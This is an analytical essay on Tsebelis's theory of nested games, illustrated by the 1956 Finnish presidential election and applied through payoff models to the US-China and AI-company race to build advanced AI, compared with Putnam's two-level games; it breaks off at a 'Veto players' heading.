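# Nested games: explaining seemingly suboptimal choices by their payoffs in other arenas, and whether this explains reckless moves in the AI race

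## What makes a choice look suboptimal

The theory of nested games is a way of explaining choices that look like mistakes. In *Nested Games and Rationality*, the opening chapter of *Nested Games* (1990), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that when a politician or party appears to act against its own interests, the observer is usually watching one game while the actor is playing several. A move that loses ground in the observed game can still be the best overall if it prevents a bigger loss or brings a bigger gain in another. Tsebelis applied the idea to British Labour Party activists, Belgian party leaders and French electoral alliances. It may also explain why governments and companies are racing to build advanced AI at a pace that some of their own leaders call dangerous.

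### The Finnish election of 1956

In the 1950s a special college of 300 electors chose Finland's president. If no candidate won a majority, the two front-runners met in a runoff. As Tsebelis tells it, three men were in contention in 1956: Urho Kekkonen of the Agrarian party, the Socialist Karl-August Fagerholm, and the conservative incumbent, Juho Kusti Paasikivi. The Communists had 56 electors. They favoured Kekkonen and disliked Fagerholm intensely, yet 42 of them voted for Fagerholm and the other 14 for Kekkonen. In a briefing written before the vote, CIA analysts thought Communist support was likely to go to Kekkonen or Paasikivi in the early balloting.

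| | Kekkonen | Fagerholm | Paasikivi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way ballot, as cast | 102 | 114 | 84 |
| Three-way ballot, had all 56 Communists backed Kekkonen | 144 | 72 | 84 |
| Runoff, as cast | 151 | 149 | – |
| Runoff against Paasikivi, had every Socialist backed Paasikivi | 144 | – | 156 |

If all the Communists had voted for Kekkonen in the three-way ballot, he would have led but fallen seven votes short of a majority, and Fagerholm would have been eliminated. Kekkonen would then have faced Paasikivi and, Tsebelis concludes, lost. (The 156 to 144 in the table comes from adding up the votes, assuming the Socialists voted as a bloc.) Instead, the Communists gave 42 of their votes to Fagerholm, which eliminated Paasikivi, the one opponent who could beat their preferred candidate. All 56 Communists voted for Kekkonen in the runoff, and he won by two votes.

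Political scientists call this strategic voting, in which an elector votes against her preference in an early round to get a better final result. A sincere voter always backs her favourite. Looking at both rounds together is enough to explain the Communists' behaviour, without bringing in any other game.

The Socialists, who could also have voted strategically, are harder to explain. Had they withdrawn Fagerholm and moved their 72 electors to Paasikivi, Kekkonen would have lost, which Tsebelis takes to be the result they preferred. They kept Fagerholm in, and Kekkonen won. Tsebelis's explanation is that the Socialist leaders would have had to justify withdrawing a candidate who was doing well to their own activists and voters. Withdrawal was the best move in the presidential contest, but the leaders would have lost the loyalty of people they depended on inside the party, so it was not their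 best move overall.

Tsebelis gives two reasons why the Communist leaders did not face the same trouble. Communist parties practised "democratic centralism", under which members obey a decision once the party has made it, so the leaders could manoeuvre without a revolt. And Kekkonen was an Agrarian, not a Communist, so they did not have to explain a vote against their own party's candidate.

The second reason does not fit the record well. The official tally, the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidential Elections 1919-1994*, lists three ballots, and Tsebelis's two rounds are the last two. The Communists had their own nominee at the start. Vanhanen's *Kansan osallistuminen presidentin vaaliin*, a study of how far Finnish voters really chose their presidents, identifies him as Eino Kilpi, the obvious choice of the Communist-led electoral alliance. So the Communists dropped their own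 candidate too. Kilpi had no prospect of winning, while Fagerholm came within two votes of the presidency, and a hopeless candidate is surely easier to give up. But the comparison now depends mostly on party discipline.

Paasikivi was also not an officially nominated candidate. He first received votes in the second ballot, when the conservatives' nominee received none, so the Socialist leaders had very little time to see that withdrawing would elect Paasikivi and keep Kekkonen out. Tsebelis cites no minutes or memoirs as evidence that fear of the activists decided the matter, and a party that was short of time, or that simply expected Fagerholm to win, would have voted the same way. Staying with Fagerholm nearly worked. Vanhanen counts 88 of Kekkonen's original electors and 72 of Fagerholm's who still supported their candidate in the deciding ballot, which means that Kekkonen's last seven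 votes came from electors who had backed Paasikivi a round earlier. If two of those seven had voted for Fagerholm, he would have been president, and the Socialists' decision not to withdraw would not have seemed to need explaining.

### Games, payoffs and best responses

Tsebelis states the puzzle in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game has players, strategies open to each player, and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan of action, which is just a single move if each player moves only once. Powell's *Some Introductory Notes on Game Theory* defines a payoff as the value a player attaches to an outcome. It reflects the player's preferences, so it can include anything the player cares about, such as money, votes, safety or revenge.

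A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a combination of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response, so no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

In these terms, the Communists' votes were a best response, because if they alone had switched back to Kekkonen in the three-way ballot, they would have ended up with Paasikivi. The Socialists' votes were not, at least on Tsebelis's reading of what they wanted, because they could have stopped Kekkonen by changing course alone. So if the electoral college was the only game, the election was not in equilibrium. This conflicts with game theorists' assumption that, given fixed rules and payoffs, every player chooses a best response. When a choice looks suboptimal, either the player is not behaving as the theorist assumes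 or the theorist has written down the wrong game.

### Who is wrong, the actor or the observer?

Tsebelis treats every apparently suboptimal choice as a disagreement between an actor and an observer. He identifies four possible sources of this disagreement, illustrated here with the Socialist leaders.

- The actor cannot choose rationally. The leaders acted from habit or jealousy, say, and did not fit means to ends at all.
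- The actor errs. The leaders wanted to stop Kekkonen and knew how to reason, but they miscounted.
- The observer misjudges the payoffs. Withdrawal looked best only to someone who left out what it would cost the leaders inside their party.
- The observer overlooks an option. The leaders had some further move, better than either withdrawing or staying in, that the observer did not know about.

He keeps the last two and sets the others aside. He argues that politics is hard to imagine without people who fit means to ends, and he defines rationality as simply doing this as well as possible. He also holds his actors to some demanding requirements, including beliefs that do not contradict one another, consistent preferences and respect for the laws of probability. He argues that mistakes cannot be common because an actor who recognises one will presumably correct it.

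That argument is sound for choices that people make repeatedly with quick feedback, like a shopkeeper's pricing. It is much weaker for a choice made only once, such as the Socialists' choice in the electoral college. Tsebelis limits his claim to actors with adequate information, which helps but excludes many of the cases where people suspect a blunder. He concludes by elimination that nested games are the only explanation left, and that conclusion is no safer than his reasons for ruling out irrationality and error.

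Tsebelis distinguishes two kinds of nested game, one for each of the two sources he keeps. He calls a setting in which a move has consequences, with its own players and payoffs, an arena. The principal arena is the one the observer is watching. In the Finnish case it is the contest for the presidency, and the Socialist party is another arena. The first kind, games in multiple arenas, covers cases where the observer has misjudged the payoffs because he looked only at the principal arena. Tsebelis models these by letting events elsewhere change the payoffs in the principal arena. The second kind, institutional design, covers cases where the observer has overlooked an option because the actor is trying to change the rules. The Finnish Socialists eventually tried that too. Vanhanen reports that in the late 1950s they came out in favour of electing the president by direct popular vote.

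The principal arena is the one the observer is studying, which need not be the one that matters most to the actor. A journalist who covered the Socialist party would have had a different principal arena and might have seen nothing puzzling. In theory, one could model every player, arena and possible rule change as a single game and solve it, leaving actor and observer nothing to disagree about. Tsebelis considers this impossible in practice, so an observer has to focus on some arena.

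Some arenas are also easier to study alone than others. Tsebelis contrasts a parliament, which debates in public and faces elections, with a jury, which the law shields from every outside consideration. An observer of a jury loses little by ignoring other arenas. Union leaders, members of parliament and heads of government answer to people in other arenas, so their choices will often surprise an observer who watches only one.

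### The AI race as a game

The phrase "AI race" covers two contests. States, above all the United States and China, compete for the military and economic advantages they expect from advanced AI. Developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete for customers, investors, researchers and the prestige of being first. In both contests a competitor can race (develop AI at full speed) or restrain (slow down to make its systems safer). People who describe either contest as a game usually treat each state or company as a unitary actor, as if it were one person with one set of goals.

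Treating a state or company as a unitary actor is a large simplification, because it leaves out every arena inside it. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on when states cooperate with no government above them, Oye (1985) points out that real states have factions and bureaucracies, unlike the single prisoners and drivers of textbook games. He notes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the cancellation is a response to a rival's move. The Socialist leaders' difficulty in 1956 lay in one of these internal arenas.

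Still, the simplification lets us say exactly when racing is a mistake. Suppose two rivals each choose once whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains the standard letters for the four possible payoffs as temptation, reward, punishment and sucker. T is the payoff for racing while the other holds back, R is what each gets when both hold back, P is what each gets when both race, and S is the payoff for holding back while the other races. How a player ranks these four outcomes determines which game it is in.

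| Game | Ranking | Example payoffs | Best response if the rival restrains | Best response if the rival races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | T 4, R 3, P 2, S 1 | Race | Race | Both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | T 4, R 3, S 2, P 1 | Race | Restrain | One races, the other restrains |
| Assurance (stag hunt) | R > T > P > S | R 4, T 3, P 2, S 1 | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race |
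| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | T 4, P 3, R 2, S 1 | Race | Race | Both race |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each rival's best outcome is to race alone and its worst is to hold back alone. If the other holds back, racing yields 4 and holding back yields 3. If the other races, racing yields 2 and holding back yields 1. Racing is better either way, so game theorists say it dominates. Both rivals therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if both had held back. The name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom does better to confess whatever the other does. A Macmillan textbook uses the dilemma to explain both arms races and price wars, which closely resemble the two AI races.

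In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst outcome for both, so if one will not swerve, the other does best to swerve. An AI race is a game of chicken if both sides racing headlong would probably end in disaster and each side would rather come second than let that happen.

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable. If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and ruins the hunt for the rest. Everybody prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go for the rabbit, because the worst outcome is to keep his post when the others have left theirs. In the AI version, each rival would gladly hold back if it could be sure the other was doing the same.

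In deadlock, each side prefers an open race to mutual restraint, so they miss no common interest by racing. Oye's example is the Cold War. If the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred racing to arms control, then conflict was inevitable and no diplomatic skill could have found a bargain.

### A puzzle depends on the game assumed

Suppose a player puts the probability that its rival will restrain at *q*. Restraint then pays *q*R + (1 − *q*)S on average, and racing pays *q*T + (1 − *q*)P. Restraint is the better move when

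*q*(R − T) + (1 − *q*)(S − P) > 0.

In the prisoner's dilemma both brackets are negative, so the condition fails whatever the player believes about its rival. The same goes for deadlock. In the assurance game the first bracket is positive and the second negative, and with the example payoffs the condition comes down to *q* > ½: a player should restrain if it thinks the rival more likely than not to do so. In chicken the signs are reversed and restraint is better when *q* < ½. (These thresholds depend on the size of the payoffs, which is why the ranking alone will not give them.)

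A seemingly suboptimal choice is one that looks worse *for the actor who makes it* than another choice that actor could have made. An observer who calls a racing state or company irrational is therefore assuming a good deal about the game and the racer's payoffs. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best response to anything its rival may do, and it needs no special explanation. Both sides end up worse off than if neither had raced, so a race can be ruinous for everyone even when no one makes a seemingly suboptimal choice. Racing that recklessly endangers the public may also be a developer's best move if the developer gives no weight to that harm.

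In the assurance game, whether racing looks suboptimal depends on what a player expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to race, racing is its best response, and fear explains the choice. If it has good reason to expect restraint but races anyway, it gives up the outcome it most prefers, and it makes sense to ask what it gains in another arena, for example from voters, investors or its own staff. In chicken, racing is puzzling in the opposite case, when a player is fairly sure that its rival will not give way.

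Racing can look like a mistake when the same rivals play repeatedly. Oye argues that rivals who expect to meet again have to weigh the gain from defecting today against the cooperation they will lose tomorrow, and that if each answers like with like, restraint can become the better policy even in a prisoner's dilemma. He adds that the payoffs must stay much the same from one round to the next, and each side must be able to tell whether the other is cooperating. Military budgets roughly meet the first condition, but a surprise attack does not, because it changes the options and payoffs in every later round. An AI race is like military budgeting if leads are short and rivals catch up, but like a surprise attack if whoever gets far enough ahead can stay there. Observers who disagree about how long a lead can last will disagree about whether racing is foolish, even if they agree on all four payoffs.

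Oye passes on the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to consider deadlock, on seeing conflict, before wondering why the parties missed a common interest. He compares this to the rule that medical students should think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats. But two rivals who both race may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in an assurance game in which neither trusts the other. The agreements they would accept are better evidence of which game they are in. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would sign an enforceable agreement to slow down together, though each would cheat if it could do so unseen. Rivals in an assurance game would sign it and keep it without enforcement, provided that each could see the other doing the same. Rivals in deadlock would refuse to sign.

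## How payoffs in a second arena change the best move

Two rivals can move from an assurance game to deadlock even if AI itself is worth the same to them as before. Suppose the leaders on both sides would lose votes if they appeared to be falling behind. That loss occurs outside their contest with each other, but it lowers their payoff from holding back. If it is large enough, it changes the ranking of T, R, P and S and may change the best move. Tsebelis builds his model of games in multiple arenas on this effect.

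### From a giant game to a small one

A little counting supports Tsebelis's view that nobody could in practice solve the "giant game" of every player, arena and possible rule change. Two rivals with two moves each can produce four outcomes, so the observer needs eight payoffs. If he also includes the voters, the legislature, the armed forces and a leading company on each side, again with two moves each, he has ten players, 1,024 outcomes and 10,240 payoffs to fill in. Repetition is worse. In *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, a chapter of a book on game theory, Rasmusen (2005) remarks that each player of a five-round prisoner's dilemma has over two billion strategies. (A complete plan needs a move for every possible record of what the other player has done so far. Five rounds give 31 such records, and 2 to the power of 31 is about 2.1 billion.)

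Tsebelis models only the game in the principal arena and represents everything else by its effect on the payoffs there. In one of his examples, an observer in the 1960s could study wage bargaining in a Western country by itself, but after 1973 he had to account for the consequences of the oil shock. He can do this without modeling the oil exporters as players. He changes what each possible settlement is worth to the unions and the employers, then solves the same two-player game again. The mathematics never goes beyond school algebra, which was part of Tsebelis's aim.

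The oil shock suits this treatment because oil prices changed wage talks, but no single country's wage talks did much to oil prices. The method works less well when people in the other arena react to what happens in the principal one. In *Understanding the Multinational Game*, Zuber (2011) examined states in which a national minority threatens to secede. The central government can keep the minority's region by giving it special powers, and this bargain is stable between the two of them. But it leaves the other regions worse off by comparison, so they have a reason to demand the same powers. Zuber adds a further game between the central government and those regions, and concludes that the arrangement is inherently unstable once all the actors are counted. An observer who treated the other regions' effect on the payoffs as fixed would have judged it stable. Zuber illustrates the instability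 with Russia in the 1990s.

The same goes for voters in an AI race. An observer can let their reaction depend on what each side does, but has to make them players again to let them organise, bargain or change their minds when a leader explains herself.

The method also needs more than a ranking of outcomes in each arena, because an observer cannot add one ranking to another. To combine the value of winning an election with the value of winning a race, the observer has to put both on a common scale, and there is rarely an obvious one.

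### The switching condition

Tsebelis describes how an actor combines arenas in *Elite Interaction and Constitution Building in Consociational Democracies* (1990), an article about countries whose rival communities share power through their leaders. When the leaders take elections into account, he argues, a "weighting scheme" determines what game they are playing overall. The simplest weighting scheme is a sum. For any combination of moves, an actor's total payoff is

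*u* + *wv*

where *u* is the payoff in the principal arena, *v* is the payoff in the other arena, and *w* is the weight the actor gives to the other arena. An actor with a weight of zero ignores the other arena, and an actor with a weight of 2 counts each point there as worth two points in the principal one.

Now hold the rival's move fixed and suppose that restraint is the better move in the principal arena. Racing is better overall if

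*u*(race) + *wv*(race) > *u*(restrain) + *wv*(restrain).

Call the loss from racing in the principal arena *L*, which is *u*(restrain) − *u*(race). Call the gain from racing in the other arena *G*, which is *v*(race) − *v*(restrain). Rearranging gives the switching condition:

*wG* > *L*.

If a leader loses 2 points against the rival by racing but gains 5 points at home, she switches from restraint to racing once her weight on domestic politics exceeds 0.4. Domestic politics affects her choice only through the product *wG* of that weight and the domestic gain, so an observer can't tell from her choice alone whether she cares a little about a big gain or a lot about a small one.

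If *v* is the same whichever move she makes, *G* is zero, and no weight can make her switch. A head of government's career may depend entirely on an election, but if voters are indifferent to AI policy, the election does not explain why she races. This is easy to miss because an important arena seems as if it must affect her choice.

Zuber gives an inequality that shows the same thing with money. A minority region has an oil field. If the region stays in the country, it keeps the revenue minus the federal government's share. If it secedes, it keeps the revenue minus the cost of leaving. The revenue is on both sides and cancels, so the region should stay if the federal share is smaller than the cost of leaving. Say the revenue is 100, the federal share 40 and the cost of leaving 30. Staying yields 60 and leaving yields 70. If the revenue were 1,000 and the other two figures stayed the same,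 leaving would still win by 10. Cut the federal share to 25, though, and staying wins by 5 at either size. Special autonomy works in Zuber's model because it lowers the federal share. (A richer field would probably mean a larger federal share too, but then the change in the share is what affects the decision.)

A payoff that depends only on the *rival's* move can remove a leader's interest in ending the race without changing her best move. Suppose a leader is in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of T 4, R 3, P 2 and S 1, and her popularity rises by 1.5 whenever the rival races, because voters rally round her. P becomes 3.5 and S becomes 2.5. Racing is still her best response to either move. But she now prefers mutual racing (P) to mutual restraint (R), which makes this deadlock, and she would turn down an agreement to slow down that she would previously have signed.

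The weight can decide which game the actors are in. In Tsebelis's account of divided societies, the leaders see their dealings with one another as chicken, while their followers may see a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. Take the chicken payoffs from the earlier table (T 4, R 3, S 2, P 1) for the leaders and the deadlock payoffs (T 4, P 3, R 2, S 1) for the followers. A leader who gives her followers' view a weight of *w* has these totals:

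| Outcome | Total payoff | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4 + 4*w* | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| R | 3 + 2*w* | 3.5 | 5 | 9 |
| S | 2 + *w* | 2.25 | 3 | 5 |
| P | 1 + 3*w* | 1.75 | 4 | 10 |
| Game | | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |

The changes come at weights of ½ and 2. A leader whose weight is below ½ gives way if the other side stands firm, but above ½ she stands firm whatever the other side does. Two leaders facing each other can therefore be playing different games if their weights differ, and Tsebelis notes that the combined game need not be symmetric.

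### A domestic gain added to an assurance game

The effect of a second arena is easiest to see in the assurance game, because both sides most want mutual restraint. The initial payoffs are R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Each leader may also gain an amount *d* (*wG* in the notation above) at home by racing, whatever the rival does, perhaps because the AI industry and the voters it employs like to see the country pushing ahead. The payoffs for racing then rise to T = 3 + *d* and P = 2 + *d*, and the payoffs for restraint do not change.

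| Domestic gain *d* | T | R | P | S | Game | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Assurance | Both restrain, or both race |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | Assurance | Both restrain, or both race |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race |
| 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1 | Deadlock | Both race |

When the rival restrains, a leader gets 3 points in the principal arena from racing and 4 from restraint, so by the switching condition she should race if *d* is greater than 1. If *d* is below 1, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium. If *d* is between 1 and 2, the leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race but would sign an enforceable agreement to stop. If *d* is above 2, the payoff from mutual racing (P) exceeds the payoff from mutual restraint (R), so the leaders are in deadlock and would refuse to sign. An observer who saw only the racing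 could not tell whether *d* was 1.5 or 2.5.

A gain below 1 matters too, even though the game is still an assurance game. With *d* added to what racing pays, the earlier condition on *q*, the probability that the rival will restrain, becomes

*q* > (1 + *d*)/2.

A leader with no domestic gain from racing does better by holding back only if she is more than 50% sure that her rival will hold back too. With a gain of 0.5 she needs to be more than 75% sure, and with a gain of 0.9 more than 95% sure. So a leader who is 70% confident in her rival would hold back if she had no domestic gain but race with a gain of 0.5. In cases like this, the leader races because of both her fear of the rival and her domestic gain, and neither would have been enough alone.

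### A domestic gain on one side only

Now suppose state A has a domestic gain of 1.5 and state B has none. Each cell gives A's total payoff, then B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 4.5, 1 | 3.5, 2 |

Racing is A's best response to either move. It gives A 4.5 instead of 4 if B restrains, and 3.5 instead of 1 if B races. B would prefer to restrain if A did, but B can work out that A will race, and then racing gives B 2 instead of 1. So both race, and A gets 3.5 and B gets 2. If both had restrained, each would have got 4.

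A's domestic gain has left it worse off overall. Compared with mutual restraint, A gains 1.5 points at home but loses 2 in the contest with B. A would have done better if its voters had not cared about the race, provided the two states then trusted each other enough to settle on restraint.

B races too, because of A's domestic politics rather than its own. Suspicion alone can push B into racing. B should restrain only if it thinks A is more likely than not to do the same, so it races if it thinks there is a better than even chance that A's domestic gain is more than 1. A then expects B to race and does so as well, even if A has no domestic gain.

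When Tsebelis calls a choice optimal, he means that it is a best response to the other actors' choices, not that it leads to the best result the actors could have had. Counting payoffs from more arenas does not remove this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or otherwise, may all achieve less than if they had pursued them less rationally. A nested-games explanation of a reckless race could therefore be correct even if every participant had good reason to wish the race had not happened.

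### When the rivals meet again and again

The discount factor, written δ, measures how much rivals who play repeatedly care about later rounds. It is the value now of one point received in the next round, so a player with a discount factor of 0.9 values that point at 0.9 now.

Suppose both sides in a prisoner's dilemma follow what game theorists call the grim strategy: restrain until somebody races, and from then on race forever. A player who keeps restraining gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who races now gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

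R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a player gains in the round when it breaks the truce, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount it loses in each round afterwards. In Rasmusen's example, where T is 10, R is 5 and P is 0, the truce holds if the discount factor is at least 0.5, which matches the formula. He says only extremely impatient players would be much tempted to break it.

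Payoffs in a second arena can lead even much more patient players to break a truce. With the domestic gain *d* from the assurance example, T − R is *d* − 1 and T − P is always 1, so in the prisoner's dilemma range the discount factor required to keep the truce is *d* − 1. A gain of 1.2 requires 0.2, a gain of 1.5 requires 0.5, and a gain of 1.9 requires 0.9. At a gain of 2 the requirement reaches 1, and no amount of patience is enough. The requirement rises because the domestic gain both makes breaking the truce more tempting and compensates the leader in every round of the race that follows.

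If people at home instead reward a leader only for being *ahead*, *d* goes into T but not into P, and the required discount factor is (*d* − 1)/(*d* + 1). It is now only 0.2 for a gain of 1.5 and 0.5 for a gain of 3, and it approaches 1 as the gain rises but never reaches it. A truce could therefore last much more easily if voters reward only a lead than if they reward racing itself, though outsiders may find it hard to tell which one voters are rewarding.

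When the prize for being ahead is very big, rivals can do better on average by taking turns at the lead than by restraining together. Axelrod (2000) notes that theorists usually require R to be higher than the average of S and T in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With R at 4 and S at 1, this condition fails once T passes 7, and taking turns becomes the better option.

In the lopsided example, where only A has a domestic gain of 1.5, A needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep a truce, while B would keep it at any discount factor because it gains nothing by breaking it. A treaty would therefore depend entirely on how much A's leader values the future, which also depends on other arenas. Suppose she counts next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's, but has an even chance of losing office before then and does not care what happens after she leaves. Her effective discount factor is 0.45,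 below the 0.5 she needs, so she races. An election whose result has nothing to do with AI could not affect a decision she makes only once, but it affects a repeated decision by making the future worth less to her.

Rasmusen shows that a constant chance of the game ending has much the same effect as this kind of impatience. A known end date makes a truce far harder to sustain. In a prisoner's dilemma both sides will race in the last round, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Both know this, so restraint in the round before can't preserve any later cooperation. They race then too, and the same reasoning unravels the truce back to the first round. This also happens when the end date is uncertain but everyone knows the game must be over by some deadline. Two rivals who were sure that one of them would have an unbeatable lead by 2030 would be in this position if their game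 was a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game the unravelling never starts, because restraining together is an equilibrium even in the last round. A change in the domestic gain from just below 1 to just above it therefore matters more than its size suggests.

Meeting the condition on δ makes a truce possible but not necessarily likely. By the folk theorem, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the game goes on indefinitely and the players are patient enough. Rasmusen points out that this includes defecting forever. So the payoffs can rule out a truce, but when they allow one, something else has to explain why the rivals did or didn't reach it.

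### Which payoffs help cooperation

This is awkward for Tsebelis, because he needs the theory to make predictions. His third chapter examines how varying the payoffs and repeating the game affect how often players choose each strategy. The book was preceded by his article *Nested Games* (1988), a study of French electoral alliances. In it, he says that others had proved propositions about payoffs and cooperation for the prisoner's dilemma, and that he had extended the proof to chicken and the assurance game. The proof requires that each player can adjust its moves to the other's over time (contingent strategies).

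A simplified version shows why that assumption helps. Let *m* be the probability that the rival restrains if I restrain, and *n* the probability that the rival races if I race. Restraint is my better move when

*m*R + (1 − *m*)S > *n*P + (1 − *n*)T.

Raising R or S increases the left side and so favours restraint. Raising T or P increases the right side and so favours racing. This is true whatever order the four payoffs come in, so it applies to chicken and the assurance game as well as the prisoner's dilemma. If the rivals match each other perfectly, *m* and *n* are both 1 and the condition is that R is greater than P, which is true in all three games but not in deadlock.

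In the assurance example where both sides get a domestic gain *d* from racing, restraint is the better move up to a gain of 2 if each side always matches the other. If each matches the other nine times out of ten, restraint pays 3.7 and racing pays 2.1 + *d*, so the leaders switch to racing at a gain of 1.6. If neither side's choice affects the other's, they switch at 1 or earlier, as in a single round. A domestic gain of 1.5 could therefore end restraint between two governments that cannot observe each other's AI programmes, but leave it intact between two that can.

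Of the four payoffs, S has the least certain effect. It does not appear in the grim-strategy condition, because a player who breaks the truce never again restrains alone. A higher S can even encourage cheating. Suppose the rival plays tit-for-tat, starting with restraint and then copying the other player's last move. A player who races once and then goes back to copying will get T and S in alternate rounds, so a higher S makes this cycle more attractive relative to steady restraint. A domestic public that comforts its leader whenever the rival takes advantage of her makes it safer for her to restrain first, but may also reduce what she loses by cheating.

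These predictions compare one actor with itself under different conditions. In the 1988 article, Tsebelis warns that an extra parliamentary seat may be worth far more to one party than to another, so he predicts how the same party behaves when its prospects change, not which of two parties will cooperate more. The same limit applies to the domestic gain *d*. The model implies that a government becomes readier to race as its own domestic gain from racing grows, but not that the government with the louder domestic lobby will be more reckless, because it may also have more to lose from racing.

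## How nested games differ from two-level games, issue linkage and multimarket contact

Tsebelis was one of several scholars in the 1980s who tried to model games that affect one another. In a footnote to *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) lists half a dozen attempts, including Tsebelis's article on French alliances, and leaves a detailed comparison for later. Such models are easy to confuse because they all involve someone with something at stake in two arenas at once, but they differ in what the second arena does. In a nested game, it changes how much each move is worth to the actor. In Putnam's two-level games, it limits the agreements a government can make. In issue linkage, it supplies something to trade, and in multimarket contact, it gives rivals another place to punish cheating.

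### Two-level games

Putnam pictures a national leader negotiating at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with party figures, legislators, government agencies and interest groups. The negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then the people each of them represents decide whether to ratify it. Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that an agreement depends on, whether or not anyone votes. For example, ratification fails if a government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the unions refuse to cooperate.

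A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would get the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. The voters can't amend an agreement without reopening the talks, so they compare it with no agreement rather than with the one they would have liked. People who would lose little if the talks failed are the hardest to please, and the more say they have, the smaller the win-set. Two sides can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Putnam thinks war over the Falklands became almost inevitable once it was clear that the British and Argentine win-sets didn't overlap.

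A leader may therefore break a promise she meant to keep. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from the deliberate cheating of the prisoner's dilemma. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress failed to ratify the change. So a state may have reason to race even if it trusts the intentions of its rival's leader, because it doubts that she can keep her promise.

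In Putnam's basic two-level game, the leader has no preferences of her own and only wants an agreement that will pass at home. A treaty that needs 67 votes in the US Senate fails with 66, and how much the vote hurts or helps her doesn't matter. In a nested game, every supporter she loses lowers her total payoff. Putnam later relaxes his assumption and lets leaders care about their standing at home. He expects them to put it first if they have to choose, and concludes that a leader can block a deal that would have passed. With that addition, the two-level game contains a nested game.

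Putnam is also less willing than Tsebelis to represent domestic politics by a fixed set of payoffs. Foreign pressure can change minds at home, an effect he calls reverberation. When it does, an observer cannot solve the domestic game first and then use the result to solve the international one.

### Does a small win-set help?

A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it may also get a negotiator better terms. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture, after Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that a negotiator's power often comes from being visibly unable to concede. Putnam reports that during the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to be acceptable to at least 67 senators.

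Suppose two states are dividing a fixed allowance of 100 units of computing power for training AI, and each wants as much as it can get. State A's legislature would ratify any share of 40 or more, and state B's any share of 30 or more, so A's share can be anything from 40 to 70. If A's legislature insists on at least 60, A's share must be between 60 and 70, so the tougher legislature may help A get more. If it insists on at least 75, no agreement is possible.

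Later formal work supports the conjecture only under certain conditions. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, points out that a smaller win-set can rule out good outcomes for a negotiator as well as bad ones. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, modelled talks between two negotiators who both face constraints at home. If one faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the more constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other gets a worse one. But when the negotiators have incomplete information, the reverse can happen, and in one equilibrium, delay leaves both worse off.

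The effect of a constraint also depends on whose voters it comes from. According to *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining* (Tarar, 2005), a president elected by the whole nation gains from being constrained. An executive does worse if the constraint comes from constituencies other than her own, which can happen in a coalition of parties with opposing voters.

In most of these models a ratifier only compares the deal on the table with no deal, so one who prefers every possible deal to none has no effect. In Humphreys's model she can reject a tolerable deal because she expects a better one in the next round. This helps the negotiator whose offer she prefers, unless she values the two offers so similarly that waiting isn't worthwhile. In extreme cases, where the negotiators are very impatient and there is little to divide, she can hurt both. In one of his examples the negotiators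 get 9 and 10 without a ratifier and 8.3 and 9.7 with one. One negotiator has to win her over, and he does it in the way that reduces his own payoff least but reduces the other's a lot.

Humphreys also finds that a hawkish ratifier helps a negotiator on questions that divide the negotiators, but on questions where they agree, a negotiator does better if the ratifier agrees too. If both governments want light inspections of AI laboratories but A's legislators want strict ones, B can win those legislators over by offering stricter inspections, and A's negotiator gets nothing she wanted. The model assumes that no agreement is the worst outcome for everyone, including the ratifier. It therefore doesn't fit legislators who would rather race than sign any treaty, and for them the simple win-set is the better guide.

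A different objection is that governments rarely ratify agreements formally. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) argues that international negotiations become electoral issues, and leaders must satisfy voters to stay in office. That makes the two-level game more like a nested one, since voters can punish a leader for an agreement without necessarily blocking it. The two effects are hard to separate. Humphreys describes a model by Hayes and Smith in which a strong domestic competitor can damage a negotiator without changing how he bargains.

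### Veto players

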